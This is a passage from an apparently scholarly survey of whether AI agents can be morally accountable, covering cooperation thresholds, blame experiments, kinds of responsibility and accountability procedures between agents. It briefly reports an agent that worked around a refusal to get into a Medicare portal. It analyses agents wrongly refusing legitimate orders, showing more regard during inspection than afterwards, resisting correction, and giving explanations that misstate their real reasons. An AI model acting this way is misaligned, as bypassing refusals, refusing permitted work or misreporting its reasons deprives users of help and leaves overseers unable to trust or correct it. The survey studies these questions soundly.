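The threshold is the same however many others contribute, which leaves agents with regard for others open to exploitation. If one of four contributors stops, it gains 0.5 and each of the others loses 0.5. If two stop, the remaining contributors end up with 1, the same as if nobody had cooperated. A lone contributor does worse still. But an agent with a weight above 1/3 keeps contributing in every row of the table, because it values the others' gains more than its own loss. As in bargaining, its owner has a reason to switch to a selfish agent.

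Agents could instead give weight only to those that contribute. This is closer to Hobbes, who allowed force where there is no hope of peace, but it makes cooperation fragile. If one of the four agents withholds, each of the others counts only the gains its contribution brings to the two other contributors, which total 1 unit, so the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Three agents with a weight of 0.4 would contribute if the fourth did too, but all three would stop if it selfishly withheld.

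However, withholding a contribution hurts everyone, including the agents that did nothing wrong. A community therefore needs accountability, a way to respond to one member in particular. The members have to find out who withheld and ask why, since the agent may have an excuse, such as a failed transfer. If it has none, they can demand the missing unit, impose a penalty or leave the agent out of the next round. If the three contributors play without it, each ends up with 2 instead of 1.5, and the excluded agent has 1 instead of 2.5. Exclusion is much harder when the shared good is an open sea or a public road.

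Before agents join, Railton would also have regulators inspect their value functions, license the agents that are reasonable in Hobbes's sense and keep the others off the internet. He expects people to game any such system, so he aims only for a critical mass of reasonable agents. The table suggests how large that mass might have to be, since in a group of four, two contributors gain nothing from cooperating. Inspection is harder than he implies, because nobody can simply read a current model's value function, and an agent may show more regard during an inspection than afterwards.

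### How much people demand of one another

Theories of responsibility often require a moral agent to understand moral reasons and act on them. Gogoshin, in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), argues that people demand much less in practice. Like Strawson, she starts from the way people praise, blame and resent one another. People mostly respond to behaviour, because they cannot see one another's reasons. They rarely ask why somebody did the right thing, so a person who helps a stranger to impress onlookers gets the same praise as one who helps out of kindness. They do ask for reasons after a wrong, but wrongdoers often invent respectable ones.

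Blame also works largely by changing behaviour. In Gogoshin's example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, and he may keep his next promise to avoid feeling that again. The resentment did not give him the moral reason he had ignored, because he already knew that he had promised. Gogoshin thinks people program one another in this way to follow moral rules.

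If so, a robot that reliably follows the same rules meets the standard that people actually apply. Gogoshin concludes that it would be a responsible agent and, on Strawson's account, a member of the moral community. A stricter standard would exclude many humans too. She does not claim that membership would give a robot the rights of a sentient being, and she leaves it to engineers to show that robots can follow moral rules reliably enough.

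Gogoshin's observation about practice is convincing, but her conclusion needs more support. People judge by behaviour because it is the evidence they have, and it does not follow that behaviour is what they care about, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever without thinking the two are the same. Someone who discovers that a friend was kind only for an inheritance will usually change their mind about the friend, even though the kind acts remain the same. She could reply that such discoveries are rare and that communities function without them. That would make rule-following enough for cooperation, but it would leave open whether it is enough for blame.

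### Whether people blame machines

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how people judge the same act by a person, a company and a robot. They gave 513 American participants one of twelve versions of a short story about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The season was either dry, and many people fell seriously ill, or rainy, and nobody did. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

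Participants' judgments depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They judged the act wrong if Jarvis knew and not wrong otherwise, and it made little difference whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They were as willing to say that the robot knew as to say that the person knew. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information", participants did not prefer it for the robot.

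Blame was less even, with the robot receiving somewhat less than the person in three of the four situations. Oddly, a robot that knew about the pollution received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when somebody is hurt, people look for a responsible human and so blame the robot less. They point out that a robot that learned from such blame could come to prefer riskier actions. The difference between the two outcomes only just reached statistical significance, though, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

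These results count somewhat against Gogoshin's emphasis on behaviour, since participants judged identical acts very differently depending on what Jarvis knew. But participants were told what Jarvis knew, whereas in life people have to infer it from behaviour. The study also gives some support to both sides of the wider dispute. People do blame machines, which suggests that the reactive attitudes can extend to them. But they seem more reluctant to do so when there is real harm, which is when defenders of the human-only view would expect them to look for a person to blame. The participants judged a single written story, before chatbots became part of ordinary life, and a survey cannot show whether those who blamed the robot were right.

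### Kinds of responsibility

Whether a machine is responsible may depend on the kind of responsibility in question. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, builds on the philosopher David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds. *Attributability* means that an act reflects the agent's character. *Answerability* means that it reflects a judgment about reasons, which the agent can be asked to defend. *Accountability* depends on the agent's regard for others, a narrower sense of the term than the relation between account-giver and account-taker. An agent can be responsible in one of these ways without the others, and Tigard suggests that some machines might be.

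Suppose an agent at the loading dock leaves pallets in front of a fire exit to save time. If it regularly puts speed ahead of safety, the act fits its character and so seems attributable to it. But Trhlik and colleagues found that the same model makes different trade-offs between outcomes depending on the writing task. The more an agent's priorities depend on its task, the less it has a settled character that its acts could reflect.

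The agent can also explain that it expected to move the pallets within ten minutes. That looks like answerability, provided the explanation describes what led it to act. People's explanations often don't describe what led them to act either, so an occasional invented reason would not disqualify the agent.

Regard for others is the hardest to judge. In Railton's sense, the agent has it if it gives weight to what the workers stand to lose. Véliz would reply that giving something a weight in a calculation is not regard. In a follow-up article, Tigard explains that he relies on two competing views of what makes anyone responsible. On the first, responsibility depends on facts that an observer could discern. On the second, it depends on how people react to an agent and interact with it. Resolving the dispute over regard would settle whether the agent is responsible on the first view, but the second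 could count a machine as responsible if its dealings with people work well enough, whatever is going on inside it.

Dividing responsibility is useful in practice even if the dispute about regard is never settled, because the company that owns the dock can ask the agent for its reasons and correct its priorities without deciding whether the agent deserves resentment. But people who lose a colleague in a fire want more than an explanation, and dividing responsibility offers them little else.

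Gogoshin acknowledges that a robot cannot feel guilt, and that people who blame it may be left with what she calls a "blame vacuum". She points out that they often face the same difficulty with humans, for example when addiction or mental disorder prevents a wrongdoer from responding to blame. In both cases she proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take on obligations the wrongdoer cannot meet and give the victim somewhere to turn. This is sensible, but people and their institutions would then be doing much of what a moral community normally requires its members to do themselves.

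### Accountability in both directions

If AI agents belong to a moral community, people should have obligations to them too. In the Devolder and Railton interview, Railton imagines a driver who makes a misleading movement to get a self-driving car to stop, then squeezes in front of it. If people did this often, the cars would learn to block such drivers in advance, and everyone would be stuck at the intersection. Railton concludes that drivers have an obligation to be honest with self-driving cars, much like their obligation to be honest with people.

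The example shows that the driver has a duty, but it doesn't show who the duty is owed to. Everyone who uses the intersection suffers if cars stop relying on signals, so the driver may owe honesty to the other road users rather than to the car.

A second example from the interview is a better test. Suppose an agent that trades on financial markets earns some money for itself and lends it to a person who promises to repay it but does not. Railton thinks the borrower has treated the agent unfairly, and not merely because humans might suffer as a result. The agent dealt honestly and relied on the promise, and Railton does not see what the borrower's private experiences have to do with the fairness of the transaction.

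Railton defends this view by arguing that much of what matters to people matters because of their goals, not because of how it feels. Institutions have interests without having feelings. He describes a college whose board members would all personally like to sell its oil shares, but keep them because they believe selling would harm the college. Donors could sue the board for neglecting the college's interest, even though it is not any member's personal interest.

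The comparison is limited because a college exists to educate people, so cheating it will usually harm some people in the end, while the trading agent's private fund serves nobody. If frustrating a goal were enough to wrong its owner, it would be hard to explain why beating a chess program doesn't wrong it. Railton might answer that the borrower, unlike the chess player, broke a promise. But then the wrong lies mostly in breaking the promise, and the case depends on whether one can owe a promise to a being that would feel no loss. For now the question is largely theoretical, because some person or company would normally own the money.

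Accountability could also run from users to agents. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, propose that an agent's help should depend partly on how its user behaves. They have in mind the way that friends hold each other to account. A friend may object if someone drinks too much, breaks a norm of mutual respect or is abusive to a waiter. An agent that never objects might leave users free to harm themselves or others, and might lead them to expect the same lack of boundaries from people. They suggest three responses:

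- *Distancing*: the agent becomes more neutral or less conversational, for example after a user insults it.
- *Disengaging*: it refuses a request, such as one for advice on cheating in an exam.
- *Discouraging*: it urges the user to reconsider, for example when someone asks how to carry out an acid attack.

Responses should be proportionate, and agents should normally start with milder ones. Lange and colleagues do not settle which norms to enforce, because these vary with culture and context. Choosing norms is particularly difficult for a general-purpose agent, because it is often unclear whether it is acting as a tutor, a colleague or a companion. The proposal is based on argument rather than experiments, and nobody yet knows whether abusive users become kinder when an agent's tone cools or merely switch to another product.

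Lange and colleagues list only harms to people. An agent that objects to insults would do so to protect the user's habits and human relationships, so the scheme does not require the agent to be a moral patient. The scheme also does not make the agent a full account-taker. The agent can refuse and ask for a better reason, but its developer decides which norms it enforces, and users it wrongly refuses have to complain to the developer.

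### Whether a contract creates a moral obligation

A defender of the human-only view can accept nearly all of this but deny that any of it is moral. An agent can have an arrangement under which it must perform a service or lose the contract. In the Devolder and Railton interview, Railton calls this an obligation but grants that there may be nothing "particularly moral" about it. An agent that keeps its word only to avoid a penalty is like Darwall's driver who yields only out of fear.

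An agent with regard for others will keep some promises that a selfish agent would break. Suppose an agent has promised to clear the loading dock at noon. If it stays longer, it gains 3 units, the neighbouring company loses 5, and the contract sets a penalty of 1. A selfish agent stays, because it still gains 2 after the penalty. An agent that gives the neighbour's loss a weight of 0.5 counts that loss as 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would gain, so it leaves.

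But if the neighbour loses only 3 units when the second agent stays, the agent counts this as 1.5 and stays after all. Its calculation leaves out the promise itself. Most people think that a promise gives them a reason to do what they said, beyond avoiding the harm that breaking it would cause. Gogoshin makes the related point that a human who lies to spare another person's feelings shows regard and may still do wrong. A weight for keeping promises would have the same limits as a weight for complying with demands. A firm rule would make the agent keep its promises reliably, but it would still be unclear whether the agent kept them because it owed this to somebody.

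In his best reply, Railton looks at what justifies moral obligations. These obligations help people understand each other, let people with conflicting goals pursue those goals together, and make lives go better. The same reasons support honesty between drivers and autonomous cars. They seem to justify having the rule, but they do not make everything that follows it a moral agent, because a railway barrier that closes on time serves the same purposes without being one. Unlike the barrier, an AI agent can respond to situations nobody planned for and help revise the rule.

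The disagreement is therefore partly about how strictly to define "moral." Strawson described a minimal sense in which morality consists of the rules that make social life possible. Agents that have regard and reliable habits could belong to a moral community in that sense. They could expect one another to cooperate and could exclude those that did not. Showing that they can deserve blame or be wronged would require a further argument.

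### Agents that can refuse

An AI agent that responds to harm and fairness must sometimes disobey orders. Railton does not want AI systems to be all-purpose tools for anyone who uses them, since users may have bad or misguided aims. He accepts that an agent able to refuse wrong orders can also refuse right ones, and calls the promise and the threat of autonomy "inextricable".

Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 orders, 10 of them wrong, and refuses 90% of the wrong orders and 2% of the right ones. It then refuses 9 wrong orders and about 20 right ones, so roughly two thirds of its refusals are mistakes. That is worth accepting if the wrong orders would kill people and each mistaken refusal causes a delay of only a few minutes. It may not be in an emergency room, where a delay that short can kill a patient.

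Gogoshin, unlike Railton, wants robots to follow human moral demands without being autonomous. She sees morality as serving a species' flourishing, and fears that autonomous robots would pursue their own flourishing at human expense. A robot of the kind she wants could still refuse an order that broke one of its rules, and people could predict its refusals better than an autonomous robot's. It would be less useful where its rules conflicted or didn't cover the situation, which is where Railton's agents are supposed to use their sensitivity to harm. It would also reliably do wrong if the people who set its rules had bad aims.

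Railton argues that it is too late to demand a guarantee that AI systems won't become autonomous, because developers are already building systems that partly escape human control. This claim has become harder to dispute since 2022. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was independent enough to work around a refusal, but the kind of independence Railton hopes for would have led it to respect the refusal. If systems escape control, people have reason to want them to have better motives, but also to limit what they can do until somebody can check those motives.

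Declining an order is much less dangerous than resisting correction. An agent could refuse, give its reason and leave a person free to overrule it or switch it off. Mistaken refusals would then do less harm, because somebody could reverse them. This would not remove Railton's dilemma, since a person with bad intentions could also overrule the agent, unless doing so required someone else's consent.

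## The view that accountability can be built as a procedure between agents

An operator can ask a delivery robot why it was late without first deciding whether the robot could deserve blame. Supporters of the procedural view think software agents can likewise demand accounts from one another, give them and judge them, whether or not they are moral agents, and that designers should equip them to do so.

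Cranefield and Oren, who study systems of many agents, ask what accountability does for human organisations and whether it could do the same for groups of programs. They leave aside whether it is an ethical duty. Accountability can help control agents, because an agent that expects to be questioned has a reason to do its task well. It can also help agents learn, because an inquiry into one agent's failure can change how all of them work. The paper sets out the problems researchers would have to solve but does not describe a working system.

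### Before anyone asks

An accountable agent has to plan knowing that it may be questioned later. It might choose a route that other operators recognise as good practice, because such a route will be easier to defend if something goes wrong. It also needs to know how good a result others may expect, which is usually less than the best possible. A taxi driver who estimated 20 to 30 minutes to the airport doesn't need to explain a trip that takes 25. Cranefield and Oren therefore want agents to reason about what is good enough, which economists call satisficing, as well as what is best.

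Thresholds are harder to set when a task has several aims. For example, a forklift agent may only have to arrive within ten minutes of the scheduled time, but must keep people as safe as it can, so whoever judges it has to treat the two demands differently. Other duties don't belong to a clear task. For example, a robot that looks after an office kitchen should clean more often when a deadline keeps everyone at work late, even if nobody has told it to.

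The agent must also decide which records to keep. A useful record covers what the agent knew at each decision, the options it considered, why it chose the one it did, and what happened. In Cranefield and Oren's earthquake scenario, the delivery robot that arrived late could defend itself because it still had its route plan and knew its map was two hours old. If it had stored only its positions, the operator would have learned that it took a detour but not why.

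Keeping a record of everything does not solve the problem, because an agent that works for two companies at once cannot give one of them its full log without exposing the other's business. The two companies may also disagree about what is relevant. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice, and expect organisations to set rules about it.

Accountability can also make people too cautious, as the political scientists March and Olsen found. Cranefield and Oren attribute this to human psychology and think rational software could avoid it. That seems too hopeful, because caution can be rational for an agent that is questioned only about its failures. Suppose a shortcut saves an hour 19 times out of 20 and loses five hours the other time. It saves 0.7 hours on average, but an agent that must answer for every long delay and gets no credit for the hours it saves has good reason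 to avoid the shortcut.

### Asking for an account and judging it

Once something has gone wrong, the account-taker has to find out which agent was responsible and decide whether an inquiry is worth the effort. Suppose a late truck delays a company by 10 minutes, and an inquiry would take 30. The inquiry isn't worthwhile for a single delay. But if the same delay would recur on 20 more days, and an inquiry has an even chance of finding a fix, it would save 100 minutes on average. These estimates are often guesswork. Much of the benefit may also go to other companies that use the same dock. If so, each company will ask for fewer accounts than would be best for all of them.

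The account-giver then has to choose what to say. A human supervisor would rarely have time to read the agent's whole record, so a short answer is easier to use, and the account-taker can ask for more. Cranefield and Oren want agents to handle "why" questions and "what if" questions, such as what the robot would have done with a more recent map.

Explaining is harder when the two sides know different things. Later in the earthquake scenario, a mapping drone passes its battery check before take-off, then falls out of the sky on a cold day. The drone probably came from a warm country, and its check took no account of temperature. "The battery passed" would be true, but it would mislead an operator who assumed that the check allowed for cold, and who might then conclude that the battery was faulty. Agents from different makers therefore need a shared vocabulary and a way to discover when they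 are using the same words for different things.

The account-taker must judge whether a failure was due to bad luck or poor work. Almost any failure has some unusual event among its causes, so an agent that could always blame chance would never be held accountable. Human institutions deal with this by settling in advance how much risk is acceptable. For example, a city that maintains its drains to handle the worst storm in 20 years can defend itself after a once-in-a-century flood if other cities maintain theirs to the same standard. No one has worked out how software agents should represent such a practice, or how to update it as new cases arise. Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models could advise on judgments and remedies, since their training data contain many examples, though the models might also invent facts.

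A tribunal that finds no fault may still recommend new precautions, for example when somebody was hurt even though a contractor followed every safety regulation.

### A remedy that caused the next failure

The operator in the earthquake scenario handled the late delivery this way. He questioned both the delivery robot and the rescue robot that had blocked its road, and found no fault with either. He still sent the supplies by drone and let robots request new aerial surveys sooner.

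The operator also wanted fresher maps in general, so he ordered the mapping drones to fly more often for a week and postponed their maintenance checks to make time. The drone with the weak battery check crashed the next day. The operator responded by sending every drone a formula for how fast batteries drain at different temperatures. A few days later, several mapping drones stopped working. His supervisor opened an inquiry and traced the failures to the missed maintenance. The operator had never asked a technician what postponing the checks would do, and the supervisor made asking one compulsory.

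Cranefield and Oren offer the story as an example of accountability improving a system, which it eventually does. But the delivery inquiry also led to the later breakdowns, because the operator looked for a fix for the missing maps without asking what that fix would use up. The "what if" questions he could ask the robots would have been just as useful for examining his own orders. An AI agent in his position could make the same mistake across a whole fleet within seconds.

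Remedies can also accumulate. Cranefield and Oren mention university staff who complain of ever more paperwork, much of it introduced after other people's failures. Every drone got the new battery check, though perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. A more precise remedy would add less work, but the supervisor would have to know which agents share the fault.

### Two earlier designs

The idea of accountable software predates today's language models. The computer scientists Chopra and Singh have described accountability as a matter of how parties ought to act "in each other's eyes". In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (2018), they define it by standing, meaning that one party is entitled to expect certain conduct of another and to call that other party to account. They distinguish this from three things that engineers often substitute for it.

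Accountability is different from traceability, penalties and blame. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for leaked records even if nobody can trace the attacker, and a perfect log will not catch someone who gets a friend to act for them. If a nurse may give a controlled drug without a prescription as long as he pays a fine, the fine is just a price, and he no longer has to account for giving the drug. When a regulator finds that a lender's algorithm rejects creditworthy Black applicants, the lender has to explain itself, but it may not be to blame, since it may have broken no rule and had no way to foresee the result.

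Standing explains why one party may ask another for an account, but not how the two should then discuss it. Cranefield and Oren object that an agent must be able to debate an account and choose a remedy, as well as reason about expectations and commitments. In the lending example, the company, rather than a program, answers to the regulator, so Chopra and Singh's design fits the human-only view at least as well as it fits accountability between programs.

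Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2017), in *Computational Accountability and Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, went further towards a procedure. They use "computational accountability" for a process that software can at least partly carry out by itself, and they propose five principles for it:

- Agents are accountable only for what they do within a single organisation.
- An agent joins the organisation by taking on a role that the organisation defines.
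- It must know what powers the role gives before it accepts.
- It answers only for goals it has explicitly accepted.
- It may state what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation may accept or refuse.

Their example is a house under construction. One worker prepares a wall with dark filler left over from another job, and the painter then cannot paint it white at the agreed price. Without the principles, it is hard to say who should answer for this, because the painter assumed the wall would be pale and the other worker did what he was told. Under the principles, the painter asks for a white wall before taking the job, the organisation makes that part of the first worker's task, and he accepts it. If he then uses dark filler, he has to answer for both the wall and the paint job that depended on it.

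The organisation is also accountable to the painter if it promised a white wall and did not arrange for one. An agent that accepts an impossible goal without stating what it would need is accountable for the failure, because it declared the goal possible by accepting it. Agents therefore have a strong reason to think before they agree to a goal.

Baldoni and colleagues left out sanctions, which other researchers had already studied. Cranefield and Oren see a larger gap in this group's designs, which suit agents that are fairly alike and share a view of the task. For such agents, a list of events is a sufficient account. But agents from rival companies may need a long debate just to agree on what the task was.

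Another problem with the principle of accepted goals is that an agent that never agreed to keep a fire exit clear would not have to answer for blocking it. In the conflicts over the Python software, none of the agents had accepted a goal of leaving the others' work alone, since none knew at first that the others existed. Baldoni and colleagues want agents not to interfere with one another's tasks, but their principles ensure this only where one accepted goal depends on another.

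### What simulated agents can show

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) tested parts of such a procedure in simulation. Agents competed for a shared resource, as users of an electricity grid or a computer network do. A monitoring program logged their actions, checked for harmful patterns such as hoarding, estimated which agents had contributed most, and adjusted those agents' rewards or limited their communication. In some runs, agents formed alliances to hoard the resource, and the alliances dissolved after the program intervened.

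The results varied widely with the settings. With 50 agents, a high penalty and some information about the whole system, the average reward was about 240 when the program redistributed part of the resource and about 4 when it did not. The paper's summary mentions up to 100 agents, but the results cover only 10 or 50, and there was no run without the monitoring program for comparison.

An extended version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), makes that comparison. It covers 87,480 runs with 10, 50 or 100 agents, plus a smaller test with up to 500 agents. In one game, the agents again requested shares of a limited resource, and taking more than a set amount was a violation. In the other, they contributed to a common pot, and contributing too little was a violation. Some runs included rogue agents, up to 10% of the total, which could behave in any way.

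The agents learned by a standard trial-and-error method. Adding the accountability program reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, with a median reduction of 11.9%, and total reward hardly changed. When a tenth of the agents were rogue, the agent that the program ranked as most responsible was rogue 97% of the time. In runs of 2,000 steps, the program took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation, although another passage of the paper gives a median of nine.

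Alqithami also switched off parts of the program to see which mattered. The table gives the violation rate in the resource game, without rogue agents.

| Agents | No accountability program | Full program | Extra penalties only | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.520 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.626 | 0.754 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.708 | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from patches, which directly change how an agent makes decisions. Neither extra penalties nor detection helped on its own. The improvement also disappeared when the program stopped estimating which agents were responsible, presumably because it could no longer identify which ones to patch.

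The failure of penalties is awkward for the paper's main theorem, which concerns them. If the program raises false alarms at a rate *α*, imposes a penalty *λ* at each of *H* steps after an alarm, and an agent can gain at most *g* by cheating, then the long-run share of violations stays below

*αH / (λH − g)*

With *α* = 0.05, *H* = 25 and *g* = 1, a penalty of 0.2 gives a ceiling of about 0.31. A penalty of 0.08 still leaves a cheat worse off, but the ceiling rises to 1.25, which rules out nothing. So the theorem can hold even when penalties make no visible difference.

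Even with the full program, the violation rate was between 41% and 63%. Alqithami also tested a much simpler device, a hard limit that cut back any excessive request and so allowed no violations. It produced slightly more total reward than the full program with 10 agents and about 11% more with 100. Where designers can state a rule exactly and enforce it mechanically, they have little need to hold anyone accountable for breaking it. Accountability is more useful for acts that nobody managed to define in advance, and the simulations included no such acts.

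Simulations like these can show only whether a monitor finds the right agent and whether correcting it helps, given the assumptions built into the game. They don't test the rest of the procedure, because the simulated agents never explain themselves, ask questions or contest a finding. The agents also never disagree about right and wrong, because the designer has defined every violation.

### When the two sides disagree about what was wrong

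Suppose a company's agent sends its forklifts along the fast route past a neighbouring company's workers. Nobody is hurt, but the neighbour's agent asks it to explain its decision. If the first agent mistakenly believed the floor was dry, the conversation may go well. With a safety weight of 0.5, it prefers the fast plan on a dry floor and the slow plan on a wet one, so once it sees the sensor readings, it can agree that it should have gone slowly.

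Suppose the floor was dry and the two agents agree on every fact. The account-giver has a safety weight of 0.3, so it prefers the fast plan and explains that it chose the better one. The account-taker has a weight of 0.7, so it prefers the slow plan and concludes that the account-giver chose the worse one. Further questions will not settle whether the act was wrong, because the account is already complete and honest. The procedure needs a standard from outside itself to resolve the disagreement.

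A rule that both sides accepted is the easiest standard to defend. If the companies had agreed that no plan may score below 6 for safety while workers are near, the fast plan, which scores 5, would have broken the agreement. The account-giver can recognise this without changing its weights. The companies would set the rule themselves or let their agents bargain over it. The side that favours speed might accept the rule in return for being allowed to decide what happens in the rear yard, where it cares more about speed.

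Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, propose that parties negotiate in this way over the rules of a whole system. Each offer would be a set of rules, and each party would assess how well they serve its values before accepting, refusing or making a counteroffer. They present this as a research challenge and have not tested it. One difficulty they raise is that people's priorities depend on context. A visually impaired traveller may want his agent to share pictures of his surroundings with friends for safety, but prefer privacy when a trusted friend is with him. A rule he accepted in one situation may not suit him in the other.

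An accepted rule also preserves any unfairness in the bargaining that produced it. A company with no other dock to use may agree to almost anything, and the workers on the floor, who are most at risk from a fast forklift, may never have had a say.

The rules of the place where agents meet can fill some of these gaps. The dock's owner could impose a speed limit on every forklift, as a road authority does on every car, so that even agents that had never met would know what to expect. Chopra and Singh regard the rules of a system as its ethics "for all practical purposes". They point out that driving schools teach people to keep their hands on the wheel rather than how to resolve grand moral dilemmas. The two driving models that pulled to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle would have had no trouble if both had followed that road's rules.

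Chopra and Singh want everyone with a stake in a system to help write its rules. In practice, the owner of a dock or an online marketplace will often write them alone, and newcomers can only accept them or stay away. The rules may also be bad. Chopra and Singh call a system ethical by a given set of values if its outcomes agree with those values. Two systems can each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. An agent that has followed its own marketplace's rules can therefore still look like a wrongdoer to an agent from another marketplace, and neither set of rules settles which agent is right.

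Even good rules leave loopholes. In the lending example, no rule prohibited the outcome the regulator found, though almost nobody would defend it. The regulator could close the gap and require lenders to report their results every quarter, but the new rule would apply only to later loans, and the lender did nothing wrong under the rules in force at the time.

That leaves judgment by a third party, which Baldoni and colleagues call the forum. The forum collects the facts, considers the acts in their context and passes judgment. The two companies could choose an arbitrator together, or a court could have jurisdiction without their agreement. Cranefield and Oren note that in medicine, professional bodies judge their own members, in some countries under tribunals set up by law.

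A third-party arbitrator has value weights too. An arbitrator with a safety weight of 0.5 would rate the fast plan at 6.5 and the slow one at 6.0, and clear the account-giver. With a weight of 0.6, the ratings would be 6.2 and 6.6, and the arbitrator would find against the account-giver. Whoever picks the arbitrator can therefore decide the case, unless the arbitrator has to apply a rule or follow earlier judgments. An AI arbitrator would have the same problem, since models differ in their values and one model's priorities can shift with the task.

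Human commerce combines all three standards. Two companies make a contract, the law of the place limits what the contract may say, and a court settles what neither company foresaw. The law should rank above the contract, because two companies should not be able to sign away the safety of workers who never agreed to it. Agents could work under the same arrangement. At each level, though, people give the standard its authority. Agents could apply the standard and even negotiate parts of it, but an agent that values speed and loses its case could recognise only that the verdict was valid, because its own values give it no reason to think the verdict was right.

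### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Cranefield and Oren trace accounts to two historical practices, following Day and Klein, who are scholars of public services. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify themselves before the assembly ten times a year. An official who lost the vote could face trial and even exile or death, so officials had strong reason to speak persuasively. The steward of an estate, by contrast, had to produce figures that an auditor could check. A language model's explanation is more like the speech, because it is fluent and may convince the account-taker whether or not it is true.

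Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Earlier studies found that a hint in a question can sway a model's answer, so the reasoning it writes out is not always what caused the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) extends the test to models' reports about their own state, such as uncertainty. When the researchers reworded a situation without changing the model's actual state, the reports changed with the wording. An account-taker could therefore get a different account just by rephrasing the question.

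*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Researchers asked some models to predict how other models would behave, with and without those models' explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best-performing models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Weak models tended to explain themselves badly, but above a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not reliably more faithful.

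These findings are compatible, because an explanation can reveal a model's general tendencies and still give the wrong reason for a particular act. If an agent says it took the fast route because a truck was due, the neighbour may correctly learn that the agent cares a lot about punctuality, even if it would have taken that route that day with no truck coming. Knowing the tendency helps prevent a repeat, but the actual reason matters more when deciding how much blame the act deserves, and explanations that leave two thirds of the errors in place are a poor basis for that judgment.

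Proponents can answer that an account-taker need not rely on the agent's word. Records show what the agent knew and did, as an estate's books did for the steward. With software, the account-taker can also answer Cranefield and Oren's "what if" questions by experiment, putting the agent back in the same situation and changing one thing, which is impossible with people. If the agent takes the fast route in 90 of 100 reruns with a truck due, and in 88 of 100 without one, the truck has almost no effect on its choice.

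The agent has to be rerun many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason why the usual tests of faithfulness, which assume that a model behaves consistently, do not suit models' explanations of themselves. Asking for an explanation can also affect how well a model performs, so an agent that expects to explain itself may act differently from one that doesn't. A rival company may refuse to let anyone rerun its agent, and if it has replaced the model since the incident, the original may no longer be available to test.

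### Control or morality

Critics can accept that all this is useful and still call it control. In the earthquake scenario, the operator rewrites the robots' rules without asking them. He needs the delivery robot's answers for the same reason a mechanic needs a car's error codes. If he had ignored the robot's defence and changed its rules anyway, he might have made a mistake, but he would not have treated the robot unjustly. A human driver in the same position could complain of an unfair hearing. Alqithami's accountability program fits the critics' description even better, since practically all of its benefit came from altering the agents themselves.

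Cranefield and Oren can accept most of this. They wanted to know what accountability does for a system, and an inquiry that uncovers a bad battery check is useful even if no one owed anyone an inquiry. They also note that much accountability between people is about control.

Chopra and Singh's more ambitious reply is that obligations between agents arise from what the agents have publicly communicated, whatever they privately believe or intend. If an agent has promised to leave the dock at noon, others can establish that it is obliged to do so without examining its internal workings. Chopra and Singh also hold that accountability involves more than the threat of punishment. For example, a nurse might give a controlled drug without a prescription to a patient whose heart has stopped. He still has to explain what he did, even though he knows that no one will punish him and people may praise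 him.

The example shows that a duty to explain can remain after any threat is gone, but not that a program can have such a duty. The nurse owes the patient and the physician an explanation because he is part of a profession and a hospital, and because he could have betrayed their trust. When one company's agent explains a broken promise to another company's agent, it may only be passing on an explanation that its company owes, as a press officer does. Defenders of the human-only view could welcome the procedure on those terms, because they want companies to answer for their agents, and a company cannot do so if its agents keep no records and cannot report what they did.

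The procedure may still be unfair to the people behind the agents. Scholars of government also value accountability because it prevents anyone from gathering too much power, but Cranefield and Oren think this purpose is probably less relevant to systems of agents. That is doubtful when agents from many companies meet on a platform owned by one of them, because the owner may write the rules, hold the logs and judge disputes that involve its own agents. Baldoni and colleagues' design gives some protection, since the organisation has to answer for breaking its commitments to an agent. But somebody outside the organisation would have to be able to hold it to those commitments, as the supervisor did with the operator in the earthquake scenario.

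## Whether harm can be traced to an AI agent and a penalty change its conduct

Before anyone can be held accountable for a harm, someone has to find out whose conduct caused it. If only humans can be morally accountable, it is enough to trace the harm to the person or company behind the agent. If agents hold one another accountable, whether as members of a community or under a designed procedure, the harm must be traced to the agent itself. Other agents must also be able to recognise that agent when they encounter it again, and a penalty must change its later conduct in some way.

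### Many hands

Suppose a scheduling agent books a delivery for the time when workers cross the loading dock. A sensor agent reports a wet floor as dry, and a routing agent sends a forklift without checking whether the crossing is clear. The forklift skids and injures a worker. The accident would not have happened if any one agent had done its job, so each can blame the other two. Or suppose two agents each stack pallets in front of the same fire exit. Either stack alone would have blocked the exit, so each agent can truthfully say that its own pallets made no difference.

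The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues draw on her work to warn that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to have any force.

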